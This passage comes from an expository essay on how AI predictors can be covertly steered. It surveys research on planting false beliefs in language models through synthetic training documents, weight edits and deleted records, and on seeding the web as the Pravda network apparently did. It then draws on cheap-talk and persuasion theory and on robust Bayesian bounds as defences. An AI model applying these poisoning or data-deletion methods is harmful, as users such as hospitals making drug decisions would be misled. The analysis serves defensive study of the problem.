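| Plain contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The claims that escaped detection were mostly those that little or nothing else in the training text contradicts. This is a problem for data-silent queries. A claim that a new drug does no late damage to the liver is much more like the Indonesian example than the gravity one.

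The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim also predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold. In Bayesian terms, a steerer needs less evidence to plant a claim that already has a higher prior.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested how much true statements counteract false ones in training text. They continued training models with up to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of true and false statements about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases when a tenth of the statements were false, in 27–33% when half were, and in more than 55% when at least nine tenths were. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the poisoned models mostly switched from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one. They preferred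 the false answer less often than the counting formula would suggest, presumably because they had already learned the right answers in their original training.

Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialised ones, which fits less well with the idea that obscure questions are the easiest to steer. But their training text contained only statements about the tested facts, with the same mixture for each. On the real web, a common fact would have far more true statements to protect it.

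*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that these results may not show beliefs, because a model trained this way may be playing a role or may give the planted answer only in some contexts. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that the model used the inverse cube law of gravity in physics problems but could spot the error when they asked it to criticise a text that contained it. This matters less for covert steering, because if the model gives the hospital the planted answer, the hospital buys the drug, however the model would have answered in another context.

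Planting a claim in the prompt is less effective than planting it in the training text. The prompted models in *Believe It or Not* used the false claims in their work but often abandoned them under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to fix this by training a model on many documents, each paired with a statement of the fact it assumes, to teach the model to treat new statements of this kind as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the belief in a longer argument, unlike models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

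An insider who can edit a model's weights may not need to plant text. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by directly altering 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks. They tested this on 1,025 false facts. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that a more recent editing technique often made a model accept a single statement but not its implications. A predictor that returns only a number for one statement might still not reveal that inconsistency.

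Planted claims can have side effects that give them away. In the experiments by Churina and colleagues, poisoned models got worse at common-sense reasoning but did about as well as before on alignment tests. Slocum and colleagues found that a model would bring up the planted claim in unrelated conversations unless the researchers took precautions.

### Deleting and copying real records

All of these experiments use false statements, which a fact-checker could in principle find. A steerer can also lead a model to a wrong answer using only true records.

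*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) describes attacks on ordinary Bayesian statistical models with explicit priors. The attacker can only delete some real observations and include others twice. In a follow-up, *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026), the attacker can target a decision instead of a full posterior. In the follow-up's two real cases, the attacker can only delete observations.

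| Data | Records changed | Original result | Result after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans to businesses in Mexico (Carreau and colleagues) | 20 of 16,560 | Effect on profit of −4.7, not clearly different from zero | Effect of 6.3, with a 95% interval just above zero |
| House prices in Boston (Carreau and colleagues) | About 30 of 404 | Effect of number of rooms: 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Zinc in soil along the river Meuse (Naveiro and colleagues) | 20 of 152 | Effect of frequent flooding: 0.42 | 0.05 |
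| Radon in Minnesota homes (Naveiro and colleagues) | 7 of 919 | Expected health cost of 2,188, so treat the home | Expected health cost of 1,976, so do nothing |

In the radon case, treating the home costs 2,000, and the attacker is a developer who would rather not pay. The seven deleted homes were in five other counties. The model uses data from other counties when making each county's estimate, which makes statistical sense when some counties have few measurements. But it also means that deleting homes in other counties can lower the estimate for this one.

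Naveiro and colleagues picked a county where the original answer was only slightly above the cost of treatment, and the original effect of the loans was close to zero compared with its uncertainty. By contrast, moving the strong effect of flooding took 13% of the data. The attacker also knew the full dataset, the prior and the likelihood. Knowing the prior may not have been necessary, since Carreau and colleagues changed similar records when they attacked the Boston data under two different priors.

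The damage to other inferences depends on what the attacker is trying to change. The estimated effect of a house's age stayed almost the same in the Boston data, but the estimate of how much profits vary changed noticeably in the Mexican data. Naveiro and colleagues simulated this trade-off with two correlated variables and 200 observations, of which the attacker could change up to 100. An attacker who cared only about the first variable could push its estimated effect from 2 to 0, but this also moved the second variable's effect from −0.8 to 0.7. When the attacker also tried to preserve the rest of the posterior, the second effect ended near −0.6, but the first fell only to 0.5. An auditor might therefore catch an attacker who targets a single estimate by checking related ones.

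Examining the missing records may not help much. The deleted soil samples were spread along the river and came from both frequently and rarely flooded sites, and deleting the 20 most obvious ones was much less effective. Checking the model's fit wouldn't reveal the deletion either, because an auditor would measure fit on the remaining records. An auditor could find the problem most directly by comparing the dataset with the original, but a hospital network that withholds its ten-year follow-up never shares the original.

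### Seeding the web

Outsiders can publish as much as they like, though they can't delete a developer's records. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies developers train on. They calculate that this could poison up to 0.27% of one well-known training dataset, well above the 0.1% they poisoned in their experiments.

The best-known suspected attempt to influence models through the web is the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit in Washington, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward to use and have few human readers, the project suspected that they were intended for language models. That is hundreds of times the 10,000 documents that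 were enough in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, although the articles cover many different claims and a developer may filter most of them out.

Researchers disagree about whether the Pravda network has succeeded in planting claims in chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues found in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that only 5% of the chatbot answers they collected repeated such claims, and 8% cited a Pravda site. They blamed gaps in available information more than deliberate manipulation, because the chatbots cited these sites mainly on narrow questions that reputable sources had barely covered.

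Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of questions, since NewsGuard asked specifically about claims that the network had promoted. Neither study establishes whether the network's articles affected the models' training. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a chatbot can cite a Pravda article that it never trained on. Someone who wants to mislead a hospital next week may not care whether a false claim comes from search or training, but the distinction matters for a predictor's prior, because a developer can block a website in an afternoon but may have to retrain a model to remove what it learned there.

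### "Source S claimed X"

LawZero would counter planted text with contextualization, which would record most of it as claims that somebody made. In the example with 50 pages, the predictor would still learn that 88% of pages call the drug safe, but it wouldn't directly learn that the drug has an 88% chance of being safe.

This removes the simplest way to plant a belief, which is to repeat a claim so often that the model imitates it. The approach hasn't been tested in practice, because Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the labelling step but don't provide a finished method. They expect errors to be rare and suggest data-quality checks and more cautious answers where errors are likely.

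Even a rare error could be serious, because a single claim mislabelled as a fact could have more effect than thousands of planted pages. If the developer uses a language model to label the records, the obvious choice when there are billions of them, that model may itself have learned from planted text. It could then label a planted claim as an established fact without anyone at the company intending it.

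The protection also depends on how the developer builds the predictor. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor trains only on labelled records and doesn't start from an existing language model. They do suggest experiments that start from one, to compare their approach with current systems. Starting from an existing model would save a company a great deal of money, but the predictor would inherit any beliefs somebody had already planted in that model.

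Even perfect labels wouldn't have stopped the attack on the radon data, since each of the 912 homes that remained was a genuine measurement.

Once the labels are in place, the predictor has to infer why each source said what it did. Bengio and colleagues attach the author, venue and date to each claim so that the predictor can learn which sources are reliable. Ordinary language models don't seem to do this well. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none at all, and models adopted the planted beliefs to about the same degree in each case. Nobody has yet run this comparison on a system trained with LawZero's labels. The evidence on ordinary models is also mixed, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models may learn to rely more on sources that look reliable.

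### When many sources agree

Suppose 20 websites discuss the drug and all of them call it safe. If it is safe, each site has a 60% chance of saying so, and if it isn't, a 30% chance. If the sites are independent, their agreement is $2^{20}$ (about a million) times more likely when the drug is safe than when it isn't.

But a single author may have written all 20 pages and would have called the drug safe in any case. If the prior probability of this is $c$, the likelihood ratio becomes

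$$\frac{c + (1-c)\times 0.6^{20}}{c + (1-c)\times 0.3^{20}}.$$

The answer depends almost entirely on $c$. In the table, the predictor starts with a 10% probability that the drug is safe.

| Prior probability of a single author | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the drug is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000,000 | 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 38 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.004 | 10% |

Evidence can get weaker as more sites agree. With $c$ at one in a million, it is strongest when 12 sites agree, at about 1,400 to 1. At 30 sites it is only 1.2 to 1, because a single author is then a much better explanation for the agreement than 30 separate judgements.

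Bengio and colleagues expect true facts to do well in this kind of comparison because one fact can explain claims from many sources, which keeps the description short. They present this as an assumption that experiments would need to confirm. Preferring short descriptions doesn't obviously favour the truth in the case of the 20 websites, because "the manufacturer's press office wrote all of these" is also a short explanation for all 20 claims.

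Sources can also agree without being independent for innocent reasons. Twenty medical reviews may all rely on the same trial, and so contain little more evidence than the trial itself. Dates and citations can reveal some of this dependence, as can the sources' record on other subjects. If the 20 sources have often disagreed about other drugs, they are less likely to have a single author. A patient attacker could build such a record in advance, but it would take more time and money.

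Somebody has to choose the prior $c$, and setting it too low or too high can benefit an interested party. If a developer sets it at one in a million, a manufacturer with 20 websites can raise the predictor's probability that its drug is safe from 10% to 81%. If the developer sets it at one in 100, the websites have no effect, but neither do independent reports of liver damage from 20 doctors, because the predictor attributes their agreement to a competitor's campaign.

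## Advice from an expert who may be biased

The hospital has to guess why the predictor gives the answer it does, just as the predictor has to guess why 20 websites all call a drug safe. Economists have studied this problem for more than forty years, mostly with stockbrokers and salespeople in mind. Their models show how much a listener can learn from an adviser who has his own interests, and how much less she learns when she isn't sure what those interests are.

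### An expert with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies one expert advising one listener. Suppose a hospital has to choose a dose between 0 and 1, and the right dose $\theta$ is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. The manufacturer's expert knows $\theta$ but wants the hospital to use $\theta + b$, because the company sells the drug by the gram. If the hospital gives a dose $a$, its loss is $(a-\theta)^2$ and the expert's is $(a-\theta-b)^2$. The hospital knows $b$ but can't check $\theta$, and the expert can tell it anything without penalty. Economists call this cheap talk.

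The expert can't credibly name the exact dose. If the hospital believed him, he would add $b$. If it subtracted $b$ to correct for this, he would add $2b$, and so on without end. He can, however, credibly say roughly where the dose lies. Divide the scale into intervals with boundaries $t_0 = 0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$, and let him report only which interval contains $\theta$. The hospital then does best to give the midpoint. For the expert to report honestly on both sides of a boundary $t_j$, he has to be indifferent at the boundary itself, so the dose he would like there must be halfway between the two midpoints:

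$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2} + \frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1} - t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b,$$

so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. If the first has length $\ell$, all $N$ of them add up to $N\ell + 2bN(N-1) = 1$. Since $\ell$ must be above zero, $2bN(N-1)$ must be below 1.

With $b = 1/20$, $N(N-1)$ must be below 10, which allows three intervals but not four. The first has length $(1 - 0.6)/3 \approx 0.13$, and the others follow:

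| Report | Range of the right dose | Dose the hospital gives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The high report is the vaguest because the expert is always tempted to exaggerate upwards. The hospital's average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it always gave 0.5 without advice. Once $b$ reaches 1/4, only one interval is left and the expert can convey nothing. There is also always an equilibrium in which he talks at random and the hospital ignores him.

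Language models don't behave like this expert. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the expert's role, told them the state and the payoffs, and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly announced $\theta + b$, from which anyone who knows $b$ can work out $\theta$ exactly. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When the prompt gave the correct number of intervals, two of the four reasoning models often stated a correct interval, the other two did so intermittently, and the remaining four models almost never did.

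This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. The listener was a statistical program that learned from each model's messages how much exaggeration to subtract, and a model would have lost even more by being vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them. People exaggerate in much the same way. In a laboratory game, Minozzi and Woon (2019) found behaviour consistent with senders simply exaggerating and receivers allowing for it, and the receivers learned more than the theory predicts.

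### When the listener doesn't know the bias

A hospital that buys a predictor rarely knows $b$, or even its sign. Suppose 40% of the new drugs in some class damage the liver, and an expert knows which ones. An honest expert tells the truth, while one in the manufacturer's pay calls every drug safe. If the hospital thinks there is a probability $s$ that the manufacturer has bought the expert, then after hearing "safe" it should believe

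$$P(\text{damage} \mid \text{"safe"}) = \frac{0.4\,s}{0.6 + 0.4\,s}.$$

| Suspicion $s$ | Probability of damage after "safe" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 6% |
| 37.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% |

The hospital refuses any drug with more than a 20% chance of causing damage. If it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that the expert is dishonest, even an honest expert can't persuade it to buy a safe drug, because a dishonest one would also say the drug was safe. The patients then go without a good drug even though the expert told the truth.

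An honest expert can still warn the hospital against a bad drug, since a bought expert never would. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found a similar asymmetry for financial analysts whose incentives investors don't know. Any uncertainty about incentives makes full revelation impossible, and under certain conditions an honest analyst can credibly deliver bad news but never good news. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, derived a milder result: investors react more to bad news than to good, and the difference grows with their suspicion. He found support for both predictions in a large database of earnings forecasts.

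Bad news can lose its credibility too. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) describes an honest adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants but is afraid of looking biased. In the drug example, calling a drug harmful proves that nobody has bought her, so she may be tempted to say it about a safe one. If she does this for a quarter of the safe drugs, the probability of damage after "harmful" falls from 100% to 73%. If she does it for all of them, the listener learns nothing from hearing "harmful". Morris shows that when the adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. An honest laboratory that belongs to a drug company might likewise raise its estimates of harm to look independent, which would slant its answers against its owner.

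How much a good track record should reduce suspicion of an adviser depends on how a hostile adviser would have behaved while building it. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), an adviser with unknown motives earns trust by being reliable, and a hostile one may do so in order to exploit that trust when the stakes are high. Suppose the hospital starts with a 10% suspicion that its expert has been bought. If a bought expert would get half of the small questions wrong, five correct answers reduce the suspicion to 0.3%. If a bought expert would answer every checkable question correctly, the suspicion stays at 10% no matter how many correct answers the hospital sees.

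A steered predictor is close to the second case. Sobel's hostile adviser has to forgo the gains from lying while he builds trust. But someone who has slanted only the prior on late liver damage gives up nothing by letting the predictor forecast recoveries accurately, and those are the forecasts the hospital checks.

People allow for bias when they know about it. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, decision makers partly discounted a recommendation for an option that they knew the expert favoured, and were more likely to choose neither option. But *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which listeners either gave biased messages too much weight or discounted information too heavily. A hospital that has never seen the prior behind an AI's prediction is unlikely to guess the right correction.

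### Asking several experts

In theory, a hospital can often protect itself very well by asking a second expert. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, explains a result that Marco Battaglini published in 2002. Suppose the hospital has to choose both a dose and a length of treatment. The manufacturer wants a higher dose but has no stake in the length. A clinic that charges by the day wants a longer treatment but has no stake in the dose. If the hospital asks the clinic about the dose and the manufacturer about the length, neither has any reason to lie.

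The trick doesn't require such a neat division. If an expert wants to push dose and length up by equal amounts, he is indifferent about the difference between them, so he can report that difference honestly. A second expert can supply the missing combination of dose and length unless his bias, whatever its size, points in the same direction as the first expert's or in the exact opposite direction.

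Even in theory, the result can fail when some combinations are impossible, as Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed in 2008. If dose and length together can't exceed a ceiling, for example, the manufacturer's expert may understate the length to leave room for a higher dose. If the experts report only one quantity, the hospital could get full revelation by threatening to do something both experts hate whenever their reports disagree. But Wolitzky notes that if experts sometimes make honest mistakes, this stops working once the biases are large enough.

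Laboratory results are more modest. Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, tested a setting where full revelation was possible and found that receivers usually got only partial information. Senders exaggerated, and receivers relied on rules of thumb. In Minozzi and Woon's experiment, a second opinion didn't improve decisions, whether the two advisers had the same bias or opposite ones.

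For AI, the nearest equivalent is to compare several independently built predictors. Under Battaglini's method, the hospital would put each question to a laboratory with no stake in it, which is sensible if the hospital knows the relevant ownership ties. But late liver damage is a single yes-or-no question, so there is no combination of questions on which an interested laboratory would be neutral. More basically, the method assumes that both experts know the truth, and two laboratories with the same uninformative data may both be ignorant of it.

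### A story that fits the data

In all these models the adviser has private information. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study an adviser who has none. Everyone can see the data, and he proposes a model for interpreting them. The listener adopts his model if it gives the data a higher probability than the model she already had, given her prior about the question. She then updates as if the new model were true.

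Suppose eight patients have taken a drug, and the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that it is harmful. Under the hospital's model, each patient has a 50% chance of a high liver reading if the drug is harmful and a 10% chance if it isn't. The first four patients have high readings and the last four have normal ones. The manufacturer's salesman points out this pattern and suggests that the first four must have had pills from a contaminated batch, which would have produced high readings whether or not the drug itself is harmful.

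| Model | Probability of the data if harmful | If harmless | Fit (average of the two) | Posterior for "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own | $0.5^8 = 0.004$ | $0.1^4 \times 0.9^4 = 0.00007$ | 0.002 | 98% |
| Contaminated batch | $0.5^4 = 0.06$ | $0.9^4 = 0.66$ | 0.36 | 9% |

The salesman's model fits about 180 times better, so the hospital adopts it and buys the drug. The model may be true, but he made it up after seeing where the high readings stopped, and he would have made up another if the pattern had been different.

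A Bayesian would also ask how plausible the story was beforehand. If it had a prior of 1 in 1,000, its better fit would raise its posterior to only 15%, and the overall probability of harm would still be about 85%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listener skips this step, so a story that fits well can persuade her even when it is far-fetched.

Fit does limit what the persuader can do. No model can give the data a probability above 1, whatever the truth about the drug. By Bayes' rule, a model that moves a claim from its prior to some posterior therefore satisfies

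$$\text{fit} \le \frac{\text{prior of the claim}}{\text{posterior of the claim}}.$$

If the hospital's own model had given the data a probability of 80%, the salesman could have raised "harmless" from 50% to at most 62.5%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this trade-off: models that fit better move beliefs less. The limit is strict for short, unsurprising records, but any ordinary model gives a long record a tiny probability, which nearly always leaves room for another model to fit better.

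Competition between persuaders doesn't necessarily help. A rival could beat the salesman by claiming that all eight readings were bound to come out as they did, perhaps because of a faulty machine. This story fits the readings perfectly and takes the hospital back to 50%, as if it had never tested anyone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to neutralise data in this way, and that a persuader with several listeners does better if he can tell each one a different story in private.

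Aina's *Tailored Stories* has the persuader speak before the data arrive, which is closer to a developer's position. For example, a salesman might give the hospital two stories about a drug before a test whose result will be good or bad. In the first, a harmless drug always gives a good result and a harmful one does so 40% of the time. In the second, a harmless drug always gives a bad result, because a reaction shows that the drug is working, and a harmful one does so 40% of the time. The hospital adopts whichever story fits the result better, which is the first after a good result and the second after a bad one. Either way, its probability that the drug is harmful falls from 50% to 29%.

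A Bayesian who gave both stories equal weight would stay at 50% after either result. In general, a Bayesian can't expect the data to move her estimate in a particular direction, because she would already have moved it. Someone can therefore steer a Bayesian predictor only by changing its starting probabilities, but can steer its readers by letting them choose between stories.

Many people seem to choose between models the way Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume. Chiara Aina and Florian Schneider reported in 2025 that the most common rule participants used in their experiments was to give all the weight to the best-fitting model, and that biased weighting often made participants more certain whatever the data were. In other experiments, advisers shifted investors' forecasts by telling them the year in which a company's fortunes had changed. The investors could see the company's past results,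 and stories that fitted those results better were more persuasive.

A predictor that gives every hospital the same probabilities can't tailor them to the reader, but it could still tailor the explanations that come with them. If it generates a separate explanation for each reader, its developer could train it to prefer the ones that readers find convincing, and the explanation that best fits a known record isn't always the most probable one.

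### Fixing the answers before the questions

In cheap talk, the expert decides what to say after hearing the question. A predictor's developer sets the prior months before a hospital asks about a particular drug, and the answer then follows from the prior and the data. This is closer to Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In their model, an adviser commits in advance to a rule for what he will report in each case, and the listener knows the rule.

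Commitment helps an adviser who always wants a sale. In the class of drugs where 40% damage the liver, an adviser without commitment calls every drug safe. The hospital therefore ignores him, and it buys nothing because the 40% risk is above its limit of 20%. If he could commit to complete honesty, he would sell the 60% of drugs that are harmless. He would sell more by committing to call every harmless drug safe, along with 37.5% of the harmful ones. A drug he calls safe would then have a 20% chance of causing damage, the most the hospital accepts, and he would sell 75% of the drugs.

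A covertly steered predictor has the same timing, but the hospital doesn't know the rule. If the hospital trusts the developer completely, the developer can sell every drug by having the predictor call them all safe. If the hospital is somewhat suspicious, it keeps buying as long as its suspicion is no more than 37.5%. This is the same figure as before because the hospital does equally well with an adviser who lies about 37.5% of harmful drugs as with a 37.5% chance that the adviser lies about all of them. A developer could put itself in Kamenica and Gentzkow's position only by publicly committing to its prior.

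Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk describes language models better, because they see the relevant input before they answer and can't commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot playing a salesman, but less convincing for a predictor whose training objective allows only one answer to each question. Even with such a predictor, the hospital still can't verify the rule.

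Advance commitment also removes the need for vagueness. Suppose the hospital learns that the developer tripled the odds against late harm, turning 30% into 12.5%. The hospital can triple the odds of harm and recover the 30% exactly, because the released predictor's slant is fixed. But the developer can change the slant in the next version. If it expects hospitals to correct by a factor of three, it can raise the slant to a factor of nine, and the corrected prediction will again be 12.5%.

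*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies the ground between cheap talk and models in which an adviser can withhold information but can't lie. A predictor covers this whole range, depending on the question. If it lies about recoveries, it fits the data worse, which works like a penalty for lying. There is no such penalty on questions the data don't bear on, so Crawford and Sobel's assumption that messages carry no penalty holds best there.

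Their assumption that the expert knows the answer fails on the same questions. If the data don't show whether late damage occurs, the predictor has no knowledge of the answer to conceal. A hospital that understood this would ignore the predictor's number and use its own prior.

### Letting the expert decide

A hospital whose software buys whatever the predictor approves is delegating the decision, not just taking advice. Delegating can be wise even when the expert is biased. In the dosing example with $b = 1/20$, letting the expert set the dose himself gives an average squared error of $b^2 = 0.0025$, less than a sixth of the error from his three vague reports. According to Wolitzky, the best arrangement is to let him choose any dose up to a cap of $1 - b$, or 0.95 here, which lowers the error slightly, to 0.0023.

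To set the cap, the hospital needs to know which way the expert leans and by how much. Without a cap, delegating to the expert is worse than ignoring him if $b$ is above 0.29. A minimum for a predictor's estimate of harm would be a comparable safeguard, but it would not protect against a competitor's slant in the other direction.

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) analyses delegation to an expert who gathers information and then makes the choice. In its model, a biased prior and biased preferences can substitute for each other. An expert who underestimates the probability of one state tends towards one action, much as if he preferred it, and suitable payments for actions can correct this bias. A biased prior can therefore make a predictor without goals, which LawZero aims to build, choose as if it had them.

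### Restricting a biased researcher

The hospital could also leave the analysis to the expert but restrict his methods. Spiess (2025), in *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned*, asks what restriction works best when a researcher knows more than the people who set the rules but may want a particular result. The researcher estimates the effect $\tau$ of a treatment in a randomised experiment, and her private prior could make the estimate more precise. But if she is allowed to pull the estimate towards her prior, she can instead pull it towards the value she prefers, $\tilde\tau$, even if she has to commit to a method in advance.

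Spiess's answer is to fix the estimator's bias before she chooses it, for example at zero. Suppose she wants her estimate $\hat\tau$ to land as close as possible to $\tilde\tau$. For an unbiased estimator, her expected loss splits into two parts:

$$E(\hat\tau - \tilde\tau)^2 = E(\hat\tau - \tau)^2 + E(\tau - \tilde\tau)^2$$

The second part doesn't depend on the estimator, so she does best by minimising the first, which is also what everyone else wants. Spiess proves that fixing the bias at suitable values gives the best guarantee against the worst researcher of this kind.

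In an example from Spiess's 2018 draft of the paper, a worker would earn \$1,190 with job training and \$1,080 without it, so the effect is \$110. A coin toss decides whether he gets the training, and the researcher observes only one of the two earnings. To estimate the effect, the researcher guesses the average of the two, subtracts that guess from the worker's actual earnings, and doubles the result, reversing the sign if he had no training.

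| Researcher's guess | Estimate with training | Estimate without | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,100 | \$180 | \$40 | \$110 | \$70 |
| \$500 | \$1,380 | −\$1,160 | \$110 | \$1,270 |

The second row adds a researcher who guesses badly on purpose. She makes the estimate much noisier but can't move its average, as long as she fixes the guess without seeing this worker's result. She doesn't have to describe her method in advance. She can give parts of the data to colleagues, who may search freely for specifications, provided each colleague's adjustments apply only to records that colleague hasn't seen.

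In *Econometrics with Misaligned Preferences*, Spiess (2023) announced a separate lecture on a similar model for explaining and regulating AI. Fixing the bias of a predictor could work for questions such as recovery rates, which an experiment can answer. Spiess assumes random assignment and warns that without it, unbiased estimation may be impossible.

An unbiased estimate is impossible on the liver question. It would have to average 100% if the drug does late damage and 0% if it doesn't. But every possible dataset is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so any estimate calculated from the data has the same average under both. The hospital could fix that average in advance, at 60% for instance, but then it would have chosen the answer itself.

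## Reporting the range of answers different priors allow

Instead of choosing one answer, the hospital could ask for the lowest and highest probabilities that a stated class of priors allows. If the class included both laboratories' priors, A's 9% and B's 80% would both fall within the published range, and swapping two numbers in the prior would no longer change what the hospital sees. Leamer's extreme bounds analysis computes such ranges for regressions, and later work computes them for Bayesian answers to questions that the data do not settle.

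### One prior for some unknowns, every prior for the rest

In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) split the prior into two parts. The first covers the quantities that the data can inform. The second covers whatever remains unknown once those quantities are fixed, and is called the unrevisable prior because no data can change it. The analyst chooses one prior for the first part, since its influence fades as data accumulate, and uses every prior that stays within the identified set for the second.

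Suppose 200 patients took an older drug ten years ago. Doctors find liver damage in 10 of them and healthy livers in 165, and they can't trace the other 25. What share of all patients on this drug suffers damage? Write $\phi_d$ for the long-run share whom doctors trace and find damaged, and $\phi_l$ for the share they lose. The true share $\eta$ is at least $\phi_d$ (if no lost patient has damage) and at most $\phi_d + \phi_l$ (if all of them do). The method then has four steps:

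1. Choose one prior for the shares of damaged, healthy and lost patients. An even prior works like one extra patient in each group.
2. Update it on the 200 patients. The average of $\phi_d$ is then 11/203, or 5.4%, and the average of $\phi_l$ is 26/203, or 12.8%.
3. Work out the lowest and highest possible $\eta$ for each combination of shares.
4. Average the lowest values and the highest values over the posterior from step 2:

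$$E(\phi_d \mid D) \;\le\; E(\eta \mid D) \;\le\; E(\phi_d + \phi_l \mid D)$$

Depending on what we assume about the lost patients, the estimate can be any value from 5.4% to 18.2%, but no value outside that range.

The method also gives a range for the probability of a claim. The lowest probability is the chance that the whole identified set fits the claim, and the highest is the chance that at least part of it does. For the claim that fewer than 20% of patients suffer damage, these are about 75% and nearly 100%. With a hundred times as many patients in the same proportions, the estimate would still range from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lowest probability of the claim would rise to practically 100%. A hospital with a limit of 20% could then use the drug without knowing anything about the lost patients.

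An analyst who assumes that the lost patients resemble the others can report a 90% interval of about 3.5% to 9.5%. An interval that contains at least 90% of the posterior under every unrevisable prior runs from about 3% to 23%. The first interval is about 70% narrower, and Giacomini and Kitagawa propose reporting that percentage to measure how much information the choice of prior added. In their application to monetary policy, every 90% interval that allowed for all unrevisable priors included zero. When they restricted only the signs of some effects, the standard Bayesian results came largely from the unrevisable prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes the same result in several other applications.

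For laboratories A and B, the method would keep the prior for "useless" at 0.50 and let the two "works" hypotheses split the remaining 0.50 in any proportion. After three recoveries, the probability of late liver damage would range from 0% to 89%, depending on the split.

### How far an assumption can move

Breakdown analysis starts from a conclusion and asks how far an assumption can move before the conclusion fails. The traced patients have a damage rate of 5.7%, and an analyst might assume that the lost patients have the same rate. Ignoring sampling error, three conclusions about all 200 patients break down at very different points:

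| Conclusion | Rate among lost patients at which it fails |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6% have damage | 8% |
| Fewer than 10% have damage | 40% |
| Fewer than 20% have damage | Never |

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2019) extends this to two assumptions at once. The combinations at which a conclusion just fails form a curve called the breakdown frontier. For example, the doctors may also have missed some damage in the 165 patients they called healthy. If none of the lost patients has damage, the second conclusion holds until the doctors have missed 6% of these cases. If a fifth of the lost patients have damage, it holds only up to 3%.

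Masten and Poirier use the method to study how having been a child soldier in Uganda affects wages. Their two assumptions are that who became a soldier was as good as random, and that a person's rank in the wage distribution would have been the same whether or not they had been a soldier. Sufficiently weak conclusions still hold under failures of both assumptions. Some stronger conclusions hold under a failure of the second, but not necessarily of the first. *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) applies the method to estimates of efficiency. One of its conclusions is fragile because even a slight change in the assumed distribution of inefficiency leaves little or no room to relax the assumption about noise.

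A predictor could also report breakdown points. In the drug example, the probability of late damage reaches the hospital's limit of 20% if the prior chance of late damage, given that the drug works, is 22.5%. The hospital's toxicologist can judge whether 22.5% is too high or too low without knowing A's figure of 10% or B's of 90%. For the payment agent, the guardrail's 1% limit corresponds to a prior of 4.5% for "only when watched". A breakdown point seems more useful than a range when someone may have slanted the prior, because calculating it doesn't use the slanted number.

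### Deciding with only a range

If the hospital has only the range, choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss usually means refusing everything new. In *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) note that this criterion gives trivial recommendations for such choices, so they use regret, the shortfall from the best decision in hindsight.

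A limit of 20% implies that giving patients a damaging drug is four times as bad as denying them a harmless one. If the probability of damage could be anything from 0% to 100%, the worst-case regret is 4 for treating everyone and 1 for treating no one. Treating a fifth of the patients lowers it to 0.8, and the regret is the same whether the drug is damaging or harmless. It would also produce some of the missing ten-year data, though many people would object to deciding by lottery who gets the drug.

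Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, give a full solution for a policy whose true effect lies within a distance $k$ of a measurable effect. If the estimate of the measurable effect has a standard error of $\sigma$, and

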